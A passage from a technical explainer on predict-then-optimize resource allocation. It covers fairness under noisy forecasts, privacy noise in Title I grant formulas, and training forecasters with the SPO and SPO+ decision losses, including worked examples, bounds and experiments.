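If the programme first shrinks each forecast towards the average, as in the section on the optimiser's curse, the two groups' shares swap exactly. Shrinkage multiplies the forecasts by 0.8 in the first group and by 0.5 in the noisier one. Their standard deviations become 0.89 and 0.71, so the noisier group now has the narrower spread. With raw forecasts, the cut-off is 1.45 standard deviations above the mean for the first group and 1.14 for the noisier one. Shrinkage reverses these two figures.

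| Rule | Places for the noisier group | Places for the other group | Average need of those served | Chance of a place with a need of 2, noisier group | Chance of a place with a need of 2, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw forecasts | 126 | 74 | 1.36 | 65% | 78% |
| Shrunk forecasts | 74 | 126 | 1.42 | 48% | 93% |
| 100 places for each group | 100 | 100 | 1.41 | 57% | 87% |

Exact forecasts would give each group 100 places and serve people with an average need of 1.75. The last two columns show that very needy people in the noisier group are at a disadvantage under every rule. Raw forecasts give that group the most places, but many of those places go to people with ordinary need whose forecasts happen to be too high.

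In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove that ranking by raw forecasts favours the noisier group whenever the programme serves fewer than half of the candidates. When it serves more than half, raw ranking favours the other group, because the few people turned away are mostly those with very low forecasts, which are more common in the noisier group. They also prove that serving both groups at the same rate selects people of higher average quality than raw ranking does, except when the programme serves exactly half and the two rules are the same. In the table, equal rates raise the average need served from 1.36 to 1.41.

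An extended version, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021), adds the comparison with shrinkage. Correctly shrunk forecasts already make the best use of the information, so equal rates can't improve on them. In the table, equal rates do slightly worse, 1.41 against 1.42. Emelianov and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to find out which kind of ranking an organisation uses before imposing a rule on it. An equal-rates rule takes places from the noisier group if the organisation ranks by raw scores, and gives it places if the organisation shrinks them.

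The proofs assume that true quality follows a normal distribution and is the same in both groups. In simulations with other distributions, equal rates never lowered quality by more than 0.1 percent compared with raw ranking, and raised it by up to 60 percent. Bias and shortlisting matter more than the shape of the distribution. If the forecasts for the two groups also differ in bias, equal rates can lower quality for some budgets. They can also lower it when the selection only produces a shortlist for interviews that is moderately longer than the number of places.

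In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps used a model like the shrunk case to explain racial differences in wages. An employer sees a noisy score for each worker and pays the productivity it expects from that score. The employer gives less weight to the scores of a group if they are less precise. With the noise levels above, a worker with a score of 2 has an expected productivity of 1.6 in the first group and 1.0 in the noisier one. At a score of −2 the expected values are −1.6 and −1.0, so low-scoring workers are paid more in the noisier group. Average pay is the same in both groups, but the best-paid jobs go mostly to the group with more precise scores. Economists call this *statistical discrimination* because it requires no prejudice and no error in the average.

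Correct shrinkage also requires knowing how noisy each group's scores are, which the scores alone can't show. Testing the same people twice can.

### Noise in grant formulas

Governments often divide money by formula. Title I, for example, gives US school districts federal money according to how many of their children live in poverty. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) simplifies the award to the number of eligible children times a cost per child. If that cost is $1,000 and the count has noise with a standard deviation of 20, a district's award will typically be off by $20,000 in any one year, but the errors will average out over many years.

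If the formula is curved, they don't. For an error e in a count x, an award formula f gives approximately

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·e + ½·f″(x)·e²

where f′ is the slope of the formula and f″ its curvature. The error averages zero and its square averages the noise variance, σ², so

average award − correct award ≈ ½ · f″(x) · σ².

Suppose a district receives $1,000 times the square root of its count of poor children, so each additional child adds less money than the one before. A district with 100 poor children should get $10,000, and one with 400 should get $20,000. With the same noise as before in both counts, the first gets about $50 less than it should on average, and the second about $6 less. The smaller district loses more because the square root curve bends more sharply at small counts.

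*Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck, 2021) derives this rule for the random noise that statistical agencies add to published figures to achieve *differential privacy*. This is a guarantee that changing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and a count that one person can change by 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 14. Fioretto and colleagues prove that, on average, a linear formula gives every recipient the correct award, and a formula whose total curvature is the same for every recipient shifts all awards by the same amount.

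*Cut-offs.* A threshold makes a formula jump, and near the jump the average error can be much larger than curvature would suggest. Suppose a programme pays $1,000 per poor child, but only to districts with at least 10, and the noise in the estimated counts has a standard deviation of 5. A district with 12 poor children should get $12,000, but noise pushes its estimated count below 10 about a third of the time, so its average award is about $9,700. A district with 8 should get nothing, but its average award is about $4,600.

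The same thing happens when the outcome is a yes-or-no decision. Some American jurisdictions have to provide ballots in a minority language, and one test is whether more than 10,000 speakers of that language have limited English. If the noise has a standard deviation of 100, a jurisdiction with 10,050 such speakers would fail this test 31 percent of the time, and one with 10,300 almost never. Fioretto and colleagues found that noise led to the wrong decision much more often in some jurisdictions than in others, and that the errors were concentrated close to the thresholds.

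They also simulated Title I grants to school districts in New York State. Small districts typically received too much and large ones too little, with some districts losing up to $42,000. The common practice of replacing negative counts with zero is a more likely cause than curvature alone. If a district has 5 poor children and the noise has a standard deviation of 20, its published count averages about 10.7 after this correction. The correction doesn't affect the count of a district with thousands of poor children, but because the total is fixed, that district's grant shrinks to cover part of the small district's gain. Curvature alone probably doesn't explain the pattern because, when a fixed sum is divided in proportion to noisy counts with the same weight for every child, the half-curvature rule predicts a very small shift towards larger districts.

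### Privacy noise and ordinary data error

Counts contain errors before an agency adds noise. The Census Bureau's estimates of child poverty, which determine Title I grants, come from imprecise surveys and statistical models. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed and colleagues (2022) compared these errors with those from added noise by simulating the grants many times. They treated the published estimates as the truth, added errors of the size the Census Bureau reports, and summed the shortfalls of all districts that received less than they should have.

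Data error alone cost these districts $1.058 billion. Adding privacy noise with ε = 0.1 raised the loss by 4.8 percent, to $1.109 billion. Steed and colleagues found that the loss from data error particularly disadvantages marginalised groups.

The size of that loss depends on how the simulation represents the unknown truth. In *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023) objected that Steed and colleagues had centred the true counts on the published estimates without shrinkage. One shrinkage method gave almost the same result, $1.060 billion, but another, which shrank districts' poverty rates instead of their counts, gave $2.385 billion. That method pulls the assumed true rates closer together, so the published grants are further from what districts should get. In their *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical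 uncertainty and privacy* (2023), Steed, Acquisti and colleagues called the proposal "a valuable improvement". Under all three methods, privacy noise adds only about $45–50 million to the loss.

The researchers also simulated changes to the grant rules. Steed's published code includes different eligibility thresholds, averages of several years' estimates and a "hold harmless" rule, which limits how far a district's grant can fall from one year to the next. The researchers conclude that such reforms can reduce the unequal effects of both kinds of error. Averaging helps because it reduces noise before the formula or threshold is applied. If errors are independent from year to year, averaging three years cuts both the noise variance and the average shift from curvature to a third. But grants then respond more slowly when poverty really rises.

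The US Department of Commerce issued an order on June 4, 2026 declaring "any use of noise infusion", meaning deliberately added noise, inconsistent with its policies. The Census Bureau now has to protect privacy mainly by withholding figures or making them coarser, for example by rounding them or reporting them for larger areas. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, expect statistics for small and rural places to suffer most. The Census Bureau expects no change to the poverty estimates used for Title I, so the larger source of error remains.

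Privacy noise matters less for the total benefit as a programme grows. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) designs private methods for choosing either individuals or whole areas to receive aid, and proves that their extra regret, relative to methods without privacy protection, vanishes in the limit. This result for the total benefit does not establish how the remaining errors fall on different groups.

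### A fairness rule that holds only for the forecasts

An organisation that worries about unequal errors may add a fairness rule to the optimiser. The optimiser doesn't know the true benefits, so it can apply the rule only to the forecasts. *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) measures how far such a rule fails when the true benefits replace the forecasts.

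In Osei's problem, each person i can receive any fraction wᵢ of a full share, from 0 to 1. The optimiser maximises the total forecast benefit, v̂·w, subject to two constraints. The shares must total at most the budget B, and the forecast benefit per head must be the same in both groups. A group's benefit per head is the sum of v̂ᵢwᵢ over its members, divided by the number of members, including those who receive nothing. The objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the shares, so this is a *linear program*. Osei calls the equal-benefit rule *demographic parity*, a term that more often means serving both groups at the same rate.

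*Two people.* Suppose each group has one member and the budget is one full share. Equal forecast benefit requires v̂₁w₁ = v̂₂w₂, and spending the whole budget requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. Solving the two equations gives

w₁ = v̂₂/(v̂₁ + v̂₂) and w₂ = v̂₁/(v̂₁ + v̂₂),

so the person with the lower forecast gets the larger share. The true gap in benefit is

v₂w₂ − v₁w₁ = (v₂v̂₁ − v₁v̂₂)/(v̂₁ + v̂₂).

Suppose the true benefits of a full share are 6 for one person and 4 for another. Correct forecasts lead to shares of 0.4 and 0.6, and each person gains 2.4. If the second forecast is 3, the shares become one third and two thirds. The rule appears to hold because both forecast gains are 2, but the second person actually gains 2.67 and the first only 2. A forecast that is too low can lose a person their place under a plain ranking, but under this rule it increases their share, because the optimiser compensates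 for a disadvantage that is smaller than it appears. If both forecasts were wrong by the same factor, the true gains would still be equal.

With many people, the fairness rule in effect multiplies each group's forecasts by a factor specific to that group, and the budget sets a single cut-off for the adjusted forecasts. People above the cut-off get a full share and people below it get nothing. Only someone exactly at the cut-off can get a fraction, so if no two members of a group have the same forecast, each group has at most one part-funded person. This result is correct, but Osei's proof moves funding between two members of the same group without accounting for the change in the group's forecast benefit, which would break the fairness rule.

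Osei concludes from it that only the part-funded people's forecasts matter when errors are small, but fully funded people's forecasts matter too. They count towards their group's benefit per head, so an error in one of them changes how much the part-funded people must receive to keep the groups equal. Errors in the forecasts of everyone with funding therefore add up. Only the forecasts of people who receive nothing can change a little without any effect.

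### Why the gap grows and then levels off

Osei tested the rule on simulated populations. Group 1 had 30 percent of the people and an average true benefit of 1.4, compared with 2.0 for group 0. Within each group, benefits had a standard deviation of 0.5. Each forecast was the true benefit plus noise with standard deviation σ. The budget could fund 30 percent of the population.

With exact forecasts, the true gap was zero. As σ grew, group 1 fell further behind, quickly at first and then more slowly. Osei fitted the curve

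gap = 0.1545 × (1 − e^(−σ/3.90)).

The optimiser's curse explains the gap, because forecasts for the funded people are too high on average. The size of this effect can be calculated for very large groups. At σ = 1, the optimiser funds about 36 percent of group 1 and 27 percent of group 0, because it must fund more people in the group with smaller benefits to make the forecast totals match. Forecast benefit per head is 0.92 in both groups, but 0.33 of that is forecast error in group 1 and 0.30 in group 0, which leaves true benefits of 0.59 and 0.62. The gap is about 0.036, compared with 0.035 on Osei's curve.

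When the noise is so large that forecasts contain almost no information, the optimiser in effect picks people at random and funds 30 percent of each group, so the gap levels off at 0.3 × (2.0 − 1.4) = 0.18. Osei's fitted ceiling of about 0.155 is lower because the largest noise tested was σ = 20, where the gap was still rising slowly. Osei also proves an upper bound that holds for any forecasts, but it is 4.04, about 26 times the level the simulations reached.

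A larger population doesn't close the gap if the forecasts stay as noisy. At σ = 0.5, the average gap was between 0.013 and 0.016 for populations from 500 to 8,000. Only its variation from one simulation to the next shrank, by a factor of about four for 16 times as many people. (An earlier run with 20 simulations for each size had suggested that the gap was shrinking too, but the trend disappeared with 100.)

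Better forecasts or shrinkage would reduce the gap. If the programme correctly shrank each forecast towards the average of that person's group, equal forecast benefits would mean equal true benefits in a large population. The gap in these simulations therefore comes from using noisy forecasts without correcting them.

### The test on census incomes

Osei then replaced the simulated benefits with real incomes from the Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. The two groups were White and Black respondents. A random forest forecast each person's income from their other survey answers, excluding race, and explained about 40 percent of the variation. The optimiser gave shares to 30 percent of the people in a test set, treating each person's income as the benefit of funding them. This would be a strange way to distribute aid, but it let Osei check the forecasts against true values for everyone.

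| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| White respondents | 121,006 | 105,835 |
| Black respondents | 8,557 | 12,529 |
| True gap per head without the fairness rule | $19,112 | $16,357 |
| True gap per head with the rule | $6,577 | $5,846 |
| Share of the gap that remained | 34.4% | 35.7% |

These are averages over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. In every California split, 29 to 40 percent of the gap remained even though the forecast gap was zero, so anyone who audited the allocation using only the forecasts would have concluded that the rule had worked.

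Osei attributes the remaining gap to ordinary forecast error, but systematic bias is a likely cause too. Because the forecast benefits were equal, the gap in true benefits must equal the difference between the two groups' forecast errors per head among the people funded. In California, the forecasts overstated the incomes of funded Black respondents by $6,577 more per head than those of funded White respondents, averaged over each whole group. Osei reports only the average error for everyone together, about $15 in one California split. A model that doesn't use race will overestimate Black respondents' incomes if they earn less than White respondents with the same education, hours and other recorded characteristics. Adding more people of the same kind to the data wouldn't remove this error, but measuring forecast error separately for each group would reveal it.

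The test covers one outcome, one pair of groups and two states, so a third of the gap may not remain elsewhere, even though the figures for California and Texas are similar. The test also leaves out *distribution shift*, a change after training in the relationship between the features and the outcome. If a recession cut wages mainly in industries that employ more of one group, forecasts that had been right for both groups would become too high for that group, and a rule based on them would give its members less than it appeared to.

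The results also concern only one definition of fairness. *Equal opportunity*, another common one, requires that people who truly qualify have the same chance of being served whichever group they belong to. A programme can meet one definition and fail the other. In the example at the start of this section, giving each group 100 places serves them at the same rate, yet a person with a need of 2 has a 57 percent chance of a place in the noisier group and 87 percent in the other. Some fairness rules even harm people they are supposed to help. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases in which such constraints leave certain subgroups significantly worse off. (A later section covers the alternative of training the forecaster itself for fair decisions.)

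## Training the forecaster on the decision: the SPO and SPO+ losses

Shrinkage and fairness rules act after training, on the forecasts or the optimiser. Elmachtoub and Grigas instead proposed changing the loss used in training, from the squared error of the two-stage approach to the decision regret of the resulting allocation. A forecast error then counts only if it changes the allocation.

In Elmachtoub and Grigas's cost formulation, c is the vector of true costs, ĉ is the vector of forecast costs, and w*(c) is the allocation in S that minimizes total cost under c.

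### The SPO loss

In this notation the SPO loss, their name for decision regret, is

SPO(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

Given n past cases with features xᵢ and true costs cᵢ, training on the SPO loss means choosing the model f, from some family such as the linear models, with the lowest average regret:

(1/n) · Σ SPO(f(xᵢ), cᵢ).

The term c·w*(c) doesn't depend on the model, so, as Liu's tutorial points out, minimising average regret is the same as minimising the average true cost of the chosen allocations, provided the records include every cost in c. Traffic records can include the travel time on every road, even those a driver didn't take. A treatment programme's records lack one of each patient's two outcomes, so an analyst has to estimate it before training on regret.

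Most machine-learning models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves them all a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Regret is piecewise constant in the forecast, so this calculation almost always gives zero and the algorithm has no direction to move in.

Other ways of minimising the SPO loss are also slow. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that sorting items into two classes is a special case of this problem. In that case, the decision is a number between −½ and ½, with a cost of −1 or +1 per unit. Regret is 0 if the forecast has the right sign and 1 if it has the wrong sign, so total regret is the number of misclassified items. Minimising that number is *NP-hard* in many settings, which means no known method is fast on every large problem.

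Training directly on the SPO loss is easier when the feasible set has a smoothly curved boundary, because the best allocation then shifts gradually as the forecast changes. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) trains models this way on a portfolio problem with such a boundary. Even then, the algorithm may stop at a local minimum.

### Deriving the SPO+ loss

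Elmachtoub and Grigas derived SPO+ in four steps. This surrogate loss is an upper bound on regret that gradient methods can minimise.

*Add and subtract the forecast cost.* For any number α,

SPO(ĉ, c) = (c − αĉ)·w*(ĉ) + αĉ·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c),

because the two terms containing α cancel.

*Let the allocation vary.* Replacing w*(ĉ) in the first term with whichever allocation makes that term largest can only raise the total:

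SPO(ĉ, c) ≤ max over w in S of (c − αĉ)·w + αĉ·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

This step uses *Lagrangian duality*, which replaces a constraint with a penalty for breaking it. Here the constraint is that the allocation must minimize the forecast cost, and the penalty is α for each unit by which its forecast cost exceeds the minimum. If α is large enough, there is no gain from breaking the constraint, and the two sides become equal. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the bound never rises as α grows. If S has corners and flat sides, some finite α closes the gap.

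The α that closes the gap differs from case to case, but the SPO+ loss uses α = 2 for all of them. Because α only multiplies the forecast, a different constant would give the same training problem with rescaled forecasts. With α = 2, the ideal forecast equals the mean cost, under conditions given below, whereas with α = 4 it would be half the mean.

*Replace the remaining minimum.* The term ĉ·w*(ĉ) is the lowest forecast cost of any allocation. It is a concave function of the forecast, which could leave the training problem with many false minima. The truly best allocation, w*(c), has a forecast cost at least as high, so substituting it raises the bound a little further and makes the term a straight line in ĉ:

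SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c).

Collecting the terms gives a form that is easier to read:

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of [c·(w − w*(c)) − 2ĉ·(w − w*(c))].

For each feasible allocation, the bracket equals its true extra cost over the best allocation, w*(c), minus twice its forecast extra cost. The loss is the largest of these values. It is never negative, because w*(c) itself gives zero.

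SPO+ is also never below regret. If w is the allocation chosen from the forecast, the first part of the bracket is the regret, and the second part adds zero or more because w has a forecast cost no higher than that of w*(c). Each bracket is a straight-line function of the forecast, and the maximum of straight-line functions is *convex*, or bowl-shaped. With a linear model, the training loss therefore has no local minimum that is worse than the global one.

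The SPO+ loss is zero exactly when the best allocation's forecast advantage over every other allocation is at least half its true advantage. In the four-person example, with costs equal to minus the benefits, Forecast A has an SPO+ loss of 0 despite its squared error of 169. Forecast B has a squared error of only 3.42, but its SPO+ loss is 2.4 and its regret is 2.

In the two-class problem, SPO+ is max(0, 1 − 2cĉ). Apart from the factor of 2, this is the *hinge loss*, which support vector machines (a classification method) have long used instead of the number of errors.

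### One training step

A convex function can have kinks, where it has no single slope. Descent methods then use a *subgradient*, which is the slope of any straight line that touches the function at that point and never rises above it. For SPO+, one subgradient is the slope of the bracket that gives the maximum:

2(w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c)).

The vector 2ĉ − c equals c + 2(ĉ − c), the true costs plus twice the forecast error. A past case therefore changes the model during training only if doubling the forecast error for that case would lead to a wrong allocation. This leaves a margin of safety around the right allocation.

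Suppose a traveller chooses between two routes, with true costs c = (1, 2) and forecast ĉ = (1.5, 1.4). The best choice is route 1, so w*(c) = (1, 0). The forecast leads to route 2, for an SPO loss of 2 − 1 = 1. The vector c − 2ĉ is (−2, −0.8), and its larger entry is −0.8. The SPO+ loss is therefore

−0.8 + 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 1.2.

The subgradient depends on the cheapest route under 2ĉ − c = (2, 0.8), which is route 2. The subgradient is 2 × [(1, 0) − (0, 1)] = (2, −2). A step of size 0.05 against it lowers the first forecast by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The new forecast, (1.4, 1.5), leads to route 1.

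| Steps taken | Forecast | Route chosen | SPO loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 1.4) | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | (1.4, 1.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (1.3, 1.6) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (1.2, 1.7) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is zero after one step, but SPO+ keeps widening the gap until it reaches 0.5, half the true difference between the routes.

A squared-error step of the same size would also have corrected this case, moving the forecast to (1.45, 1.46). The two losses differ more when a forecast is inaccurate but still leads to the best decision. If the forecast were (1, 5), the SPO+ loss would be zero and training would leave the forecast unchanged. Squared error would pull the 5 towards 2, which in a simple model could make the forecasts for other cases worse.

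The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters rather than the forecasts. For a linear model ĉ = Bx, where B is a grid of weights with a row for each cost and a column for each feature, it multiplies the subgradient for each cost by the value of each feature to get the subgradient for each weight. At every step it draws a few past cases at random (Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest 5 or 10), solves the allocation problem for 2ĉ − c in each, and averages the resulting subgradients. It also uses w*(c), which the analyst can compute once in advance because it never changes.

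This method uses only the optimiser's solutions, so it works with any solver. When linear constraints define S, an analyst can instead write the whole training problem as one large optimisation problem and give it to a commercial solver. This is more precise but becomes too slow for large data sets.

### When SPO+ leads to the right forecast

Because SPO+ only stands in for regret, minimising it could produce the wrong forecasts. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that it doesn't if the data are unlimited, the model can take any form, and four conditions hold for each set of features:

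- The true costs have a positive probability density everywhere, as in a normal distribution.
- The costs are symmetric about their mean, so that any deviation from it is as likely as the opposite deviation.
- At the mean costs, one allocation is strictly the cheapest.
- The feasible set contains more than one allocation.

The mean is then the only forecast that minimises the expected SPO+ loss, and it also minimises expected regret. Statisticians call this property *Fisher consistency*.

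The proof starts from the condition that the subgradient averages zero at a minimum, so the average of w*(c) must equal the average of w*(2ĉ − c). When ĉ is the mean of c, 2ĉ − c is the mirror image of c about the mean. The distribution is symmetric, so c and its mirror image are equally likely and the two averages match. The positive density rules out any other minimum.

If the cost distribution isn't symmetric, SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision even with unlimited data. Suppose a programme must decide whether to take up a project that has a 60 percent chance of saving 1, which is a cost of −1, and a 40 percent chance of costing 4. The mean cost is 1, so the programme should reject the project. For a forecast cost ĉ, the SPO+ loss is max(0, 1 + 2ĉ) if the project saves money and max(0, 4 − 2ĉ) if it doesn't. The expected loss is 2.6 at the correct forecast of 1, but it reaches its minimum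 of 2 at a forecast of −0.5. A model trained on SPO+ would therefore forecast a saving, and the programme would take up the project. Spreading each outcome into a narrow bell curve would make the density positive everywhere without changing this result, so the error comes from the skew.

Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with two projects that each have a mean cost of 2, where SPO+ leads to a forecast of 0 for both. They also use a second example to show that symmetry alone is not enough. A programme can choose one of two options or neither, and the costs are (−2, 1) or (0, −1) with equal chance. The first option is better on average, but one of the forecasts that minimise SPO+ leads the programme to choose the second.

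Minimizing squared error also leads to the mean, without needing the symmetry condition, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer SPO+. Any advantage of SPO+ has to come from cases the theorem doesn't cover, where the model is too simple to represent the mean or the data are limited.

### How much data the guarantees require

With limited data, training brings the SPO+ loss close to its minimum but not all the way. Liu and Grigas show that the conditions of the consistency theorem don't guarantee low excess regret in this case. If the costs cluster tightly around two distant points, a forecast can have substantial excess regret even though its excess SPO+ loss is arbitrarily close to zero. Liu and Grigas therefore require the density of the costs to be at least a fixed fraction of a normal distribution's density everywhere.

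Under that condition, if the feasible set has flat sides, guaranteeing excess regret below a small ε requires an excess SPO+ loss below a constant times ε². Halving the regret bound therefore requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. For squared error, excess regret is at most the diameter of S times the square root of the excess squared error.

Liu and Grigas combine their result with standard learning theory to bound regret for n past cases:

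| Training loss | Feasible set | Bound on excess regret shrinks like | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | Flat sides and corners | 1/n^(1/4) | 16 times as much |
| SPO+ | Smoothly curved | 1/√n | 4 times as much |
| Squared error | Flat sides and corners | 1/√n | 4 times as much |

The figure for squared error comes from earlier work that Liu and Grigas cite. They left open whether the SPO+ bound of 1/n^(1/4) could be improved. That bound is very loose because its constant contains a factor that grows at least 2.1-fold with each additional unknown cost and is more than 800 with ten costs.

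Their bounds also assume that the model family contains the true conditional mean. Squared error works well under that assumption too, so the bounds don't explain the gains from SPO+ with misspecified models.

El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, studied a different gap, between the regret a model shows on its training cases and the regret it will have on new ones. Their bounds hold for any training method. For a linear model with p features and d unknown costs, and a feasible set with K corners, the gap is at most roughly

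2ω · √(2dp · log(nK²)/n),

where ω is the largest possible regret. K matters little because it appears inside a logarithm. A programme that chooses 20 people out of 100 has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible allocations, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 48.

These worst-case limits are far from tight. For a network of 40 roads with 70 possible routes, and forecasts based on five features, the limit with 5,000 past cases is 2.3 times the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. Bringing the limit down to a tenth of the largest possible regret takes nearly 4 million cases.

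For feasible sets with smoothly curved edges, El Balghiti and colleagues prove bounds that don't depend directly on the number of features or costs. These bounds count a forecast close to zero as a partial failure, because a small error could completely change its direction.

### The original experiments

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on a simulated network of that size, a 5×5 grid in which a traveller goes from the north-west corner to the south-east corner using 40 roads. Five random features determined each road's cost through the formula

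cost = ((s + 3)^deg + 1) × noise,

where s is a weighted sum of the features that differs from road to road. The power, deg, ranged over 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a power of 1, raising s from 0 to 1 raises the cost from 4 to 5. With a power of 8, the same change raises it from 6,562 to 65,537. The noise factor was either absent or drawn evenly from between 0.5 and 1.5.

They trained linear models with the SPO+, squared error and absolute error losses. Because these models were linear, they were more misspecified the higher the power in the true relationship. They also trained random forests, which can learn curved relationships. The training sets had 100, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. They ran 50 simulations for each combination of settings and measured total regret on 10,000 new cases as a share of the lowest possible total cost.

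With powers of 1 and 2, the three linear models performed about equally well, though squared error did slightly better when there was noise. At higher powers, SPO+ was generally the best method, and squared error did badly, probably because a few very large costs dominated the fit.

Random forests compared better when there was more data. With 100 or 1,000 cases they were usually the worst method, although with 1,000 cases and powers of 6 or 8 they beat squared error and lost clearly only to SPO+. With 5,000 cases they did about as well as SPO+. In this test, training a simple model on the decision was an alternative to collecting enough data for a flexible one.

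Training on SPO+ took about a second for 100 cases, 5 to 30 seconds for 1,000 and 1 to 15 minutes for 5,000, while the other methods took a few seconds.

The portfolio experiment had 50 assets, five features and a limit on the variance of the portfolio's return. Training sets had 100 or 1,000 cases, and the powers were 1, 4, 8 and 16. The pattern was similar, but SPO+ needed higher powers to outperform the other methods. Elmachtoub and Grigas concluded that SPO+ was always the best method or close to it.

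Both experiments used simulated data with symmetric noise, as the consistency theorem requires, and mainly varied the degree of misspecification. They show how SPO+ responds to misspecification, but not how much of it real forecasting problems contain.

Liu and Grigas later ran their own simulated portfolio test, using linear models and neural networks, with 50 assets and a constraint that forced the portfolio to be diverse. At powers of 1 and 2 the training losses again gave similar results, and at higher powers the two decision-based losses did best. For the neural networks, training directly on the SPO loss worked better than training on SPO+. Direct training was possible because the feasible set was curved.

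### Hard discrete problems

Many allocation problems involve yes-or-no choices, such as which tasks to run on which machine and when, and are slow to solve. The SPO+ loss still applies, because training needs only the solver's answers. But training can be slow, because each of its many passes through the data requires solving one problem for every past case.

In *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Mandi, Demirović and colleagues (2019) tested solving the *relaxed* problem during training, which permits fractions, such as 0.8 of an item, and is much quicker to solve. The exact solver still produces the final allocation.

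The relaxed answer can differ from the exact one. Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms and the available items are A (6 kg, worth 9), B (5 kg, worth 7) and C (5 kg, worth 6). The relaxed solution is all of A and four fifths of B, worth 14.6. If items can't be split, the best choice is B and C, worth 13. But with a single weight limit, the relaxed solution needs at most one fractional item, so the two solutions tend to be close when many items fit.

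The researchers used half-hourly electricity prices from Ireland between November 2011 and December 2013, with 552 days for training and 177 for testing. A linear model forecast the prices. In one set of problems, the optimiser chose which half-hours to include under a capacity limit, and in another it scheduled tasks on machines to minimise energy costs. To strengthen the baseline, a model trained on squared error, the researchers kept the version with the lowest regret on a separate set of days.

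Training on the relaxed problem led to regret very similar to that from training on the exact one, and both beat the baseline in the three problems for which Mandi and colleagues plotted the full course of training. Training on the relaxed problem reached that regret much sooner. Starting each solve from an earlier solution saved more time, cutting one pass through the data from 6.5–10 seconds to 1–2.5 seconds. Training on squared error before switching to SPO+ made little difference in the end.

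They then tried five much larger scheduling problems from a public competition, each with 200 tasks, 10 machines and 288 five-minute slots a day. Solving even the relaxed version took 30 to 150 seconds, so one pass through the training days would have taken about nine hours. They limited SPO+ to six hours of solver time, enough for only 50 to 80 percent of one pass.

| Schedule | Lowest regret with squared error | SPO+ after 2 hours | SPO+ after 4 hours | SPO+ after 6 hours |
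|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,059 | 72,662 | 74,572 | 79,990 |
| 2 | 123,738 | 120,800 | 110,944 | 114,800 |
| 3 | 119,000 | 108,748 | 102,203 | 112,970 |
| 4 | 126,755 | 109,694 | 99,657 | 97,351 |
| 5 | 120,949 | 118,946 | 116,960 | 118,460 |

SPO+ had lower regret at every point. After six hours, the improvement was between 2 and 7 percent on four schedules and 23 percent on the fifth. On those four schedules, regret was higher after six hours than earlier, so it matters when training stops. Choosing when to stop is slow, because measuring regret on the 177 test days took about three hours. The figures come from a single run per schedule, and they measure regret on the relaxed problem, because nobody knew the exact solutions.

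Training on the relaxed problem works less well when only a few items fit and a single fractional item makes up much of the total. *Divide and Learn* (2020) found that it led to higher regret in low-capacity problems than methods that solved the exact problem during training. In Mandi and colleagues' own tests, a rival method also beat relaxed SPO+ at the lowest capacities when items had different weights. On one of the scheduling problems in *Divide and Learn*, ordinary regression had the lowest regret of any method tested.

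## Other ways to train through the optimiser

SPO+ works only when the objective is linear in the unknown quantities. Scheduling power stations and stocking clinics need other training methods, and researchers have also proposed rivals to SPO+ for linear problems. Most of these methods start from the chain rule of calculus, which splits the effect of a model parameter on the outcome into three factors:

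(change in outcome per change in allocation) × (change in allocation per change in forecast) × (change in forecast per change in parameter).

The outer two factors are routine to calculate. As the previous section explained, the middle one is almost always zero in a problem such as choosing k people. The methods differ mainly in how they replace this factor or avoid needing it.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

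When the best allocation changes smoothly with the forecast, calculus gives the middle factor exactly. The best allocation satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which mean roughly that no permitted change would improve the objective. If the forecast changes slightly, the allocation has to change so that the equations still hold. Differentiating them gives a system of linear equations whose solution is the rate at which the allocation changes with the forecast.

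Choosing k people is not a smooth problem, so Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, allow fractional shares during training and subtract a quadratic term from the objective. The optimiser then maximises

v̂·w − γ‖w‖².

Take Forecast B from the four-person example, (9, 6.9, 7.1, 3), with γ = 0.5. Without the extra term, persons 1 and 3 get the two places. With it, person 1 gets a full place, person 4 gets nothing, and persons 2 and 3 share the other place. For those two, the conditions are

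6.9 − w₂ = λ, 7.1 − w₃ = λ and w₂ + w₃ = 1,

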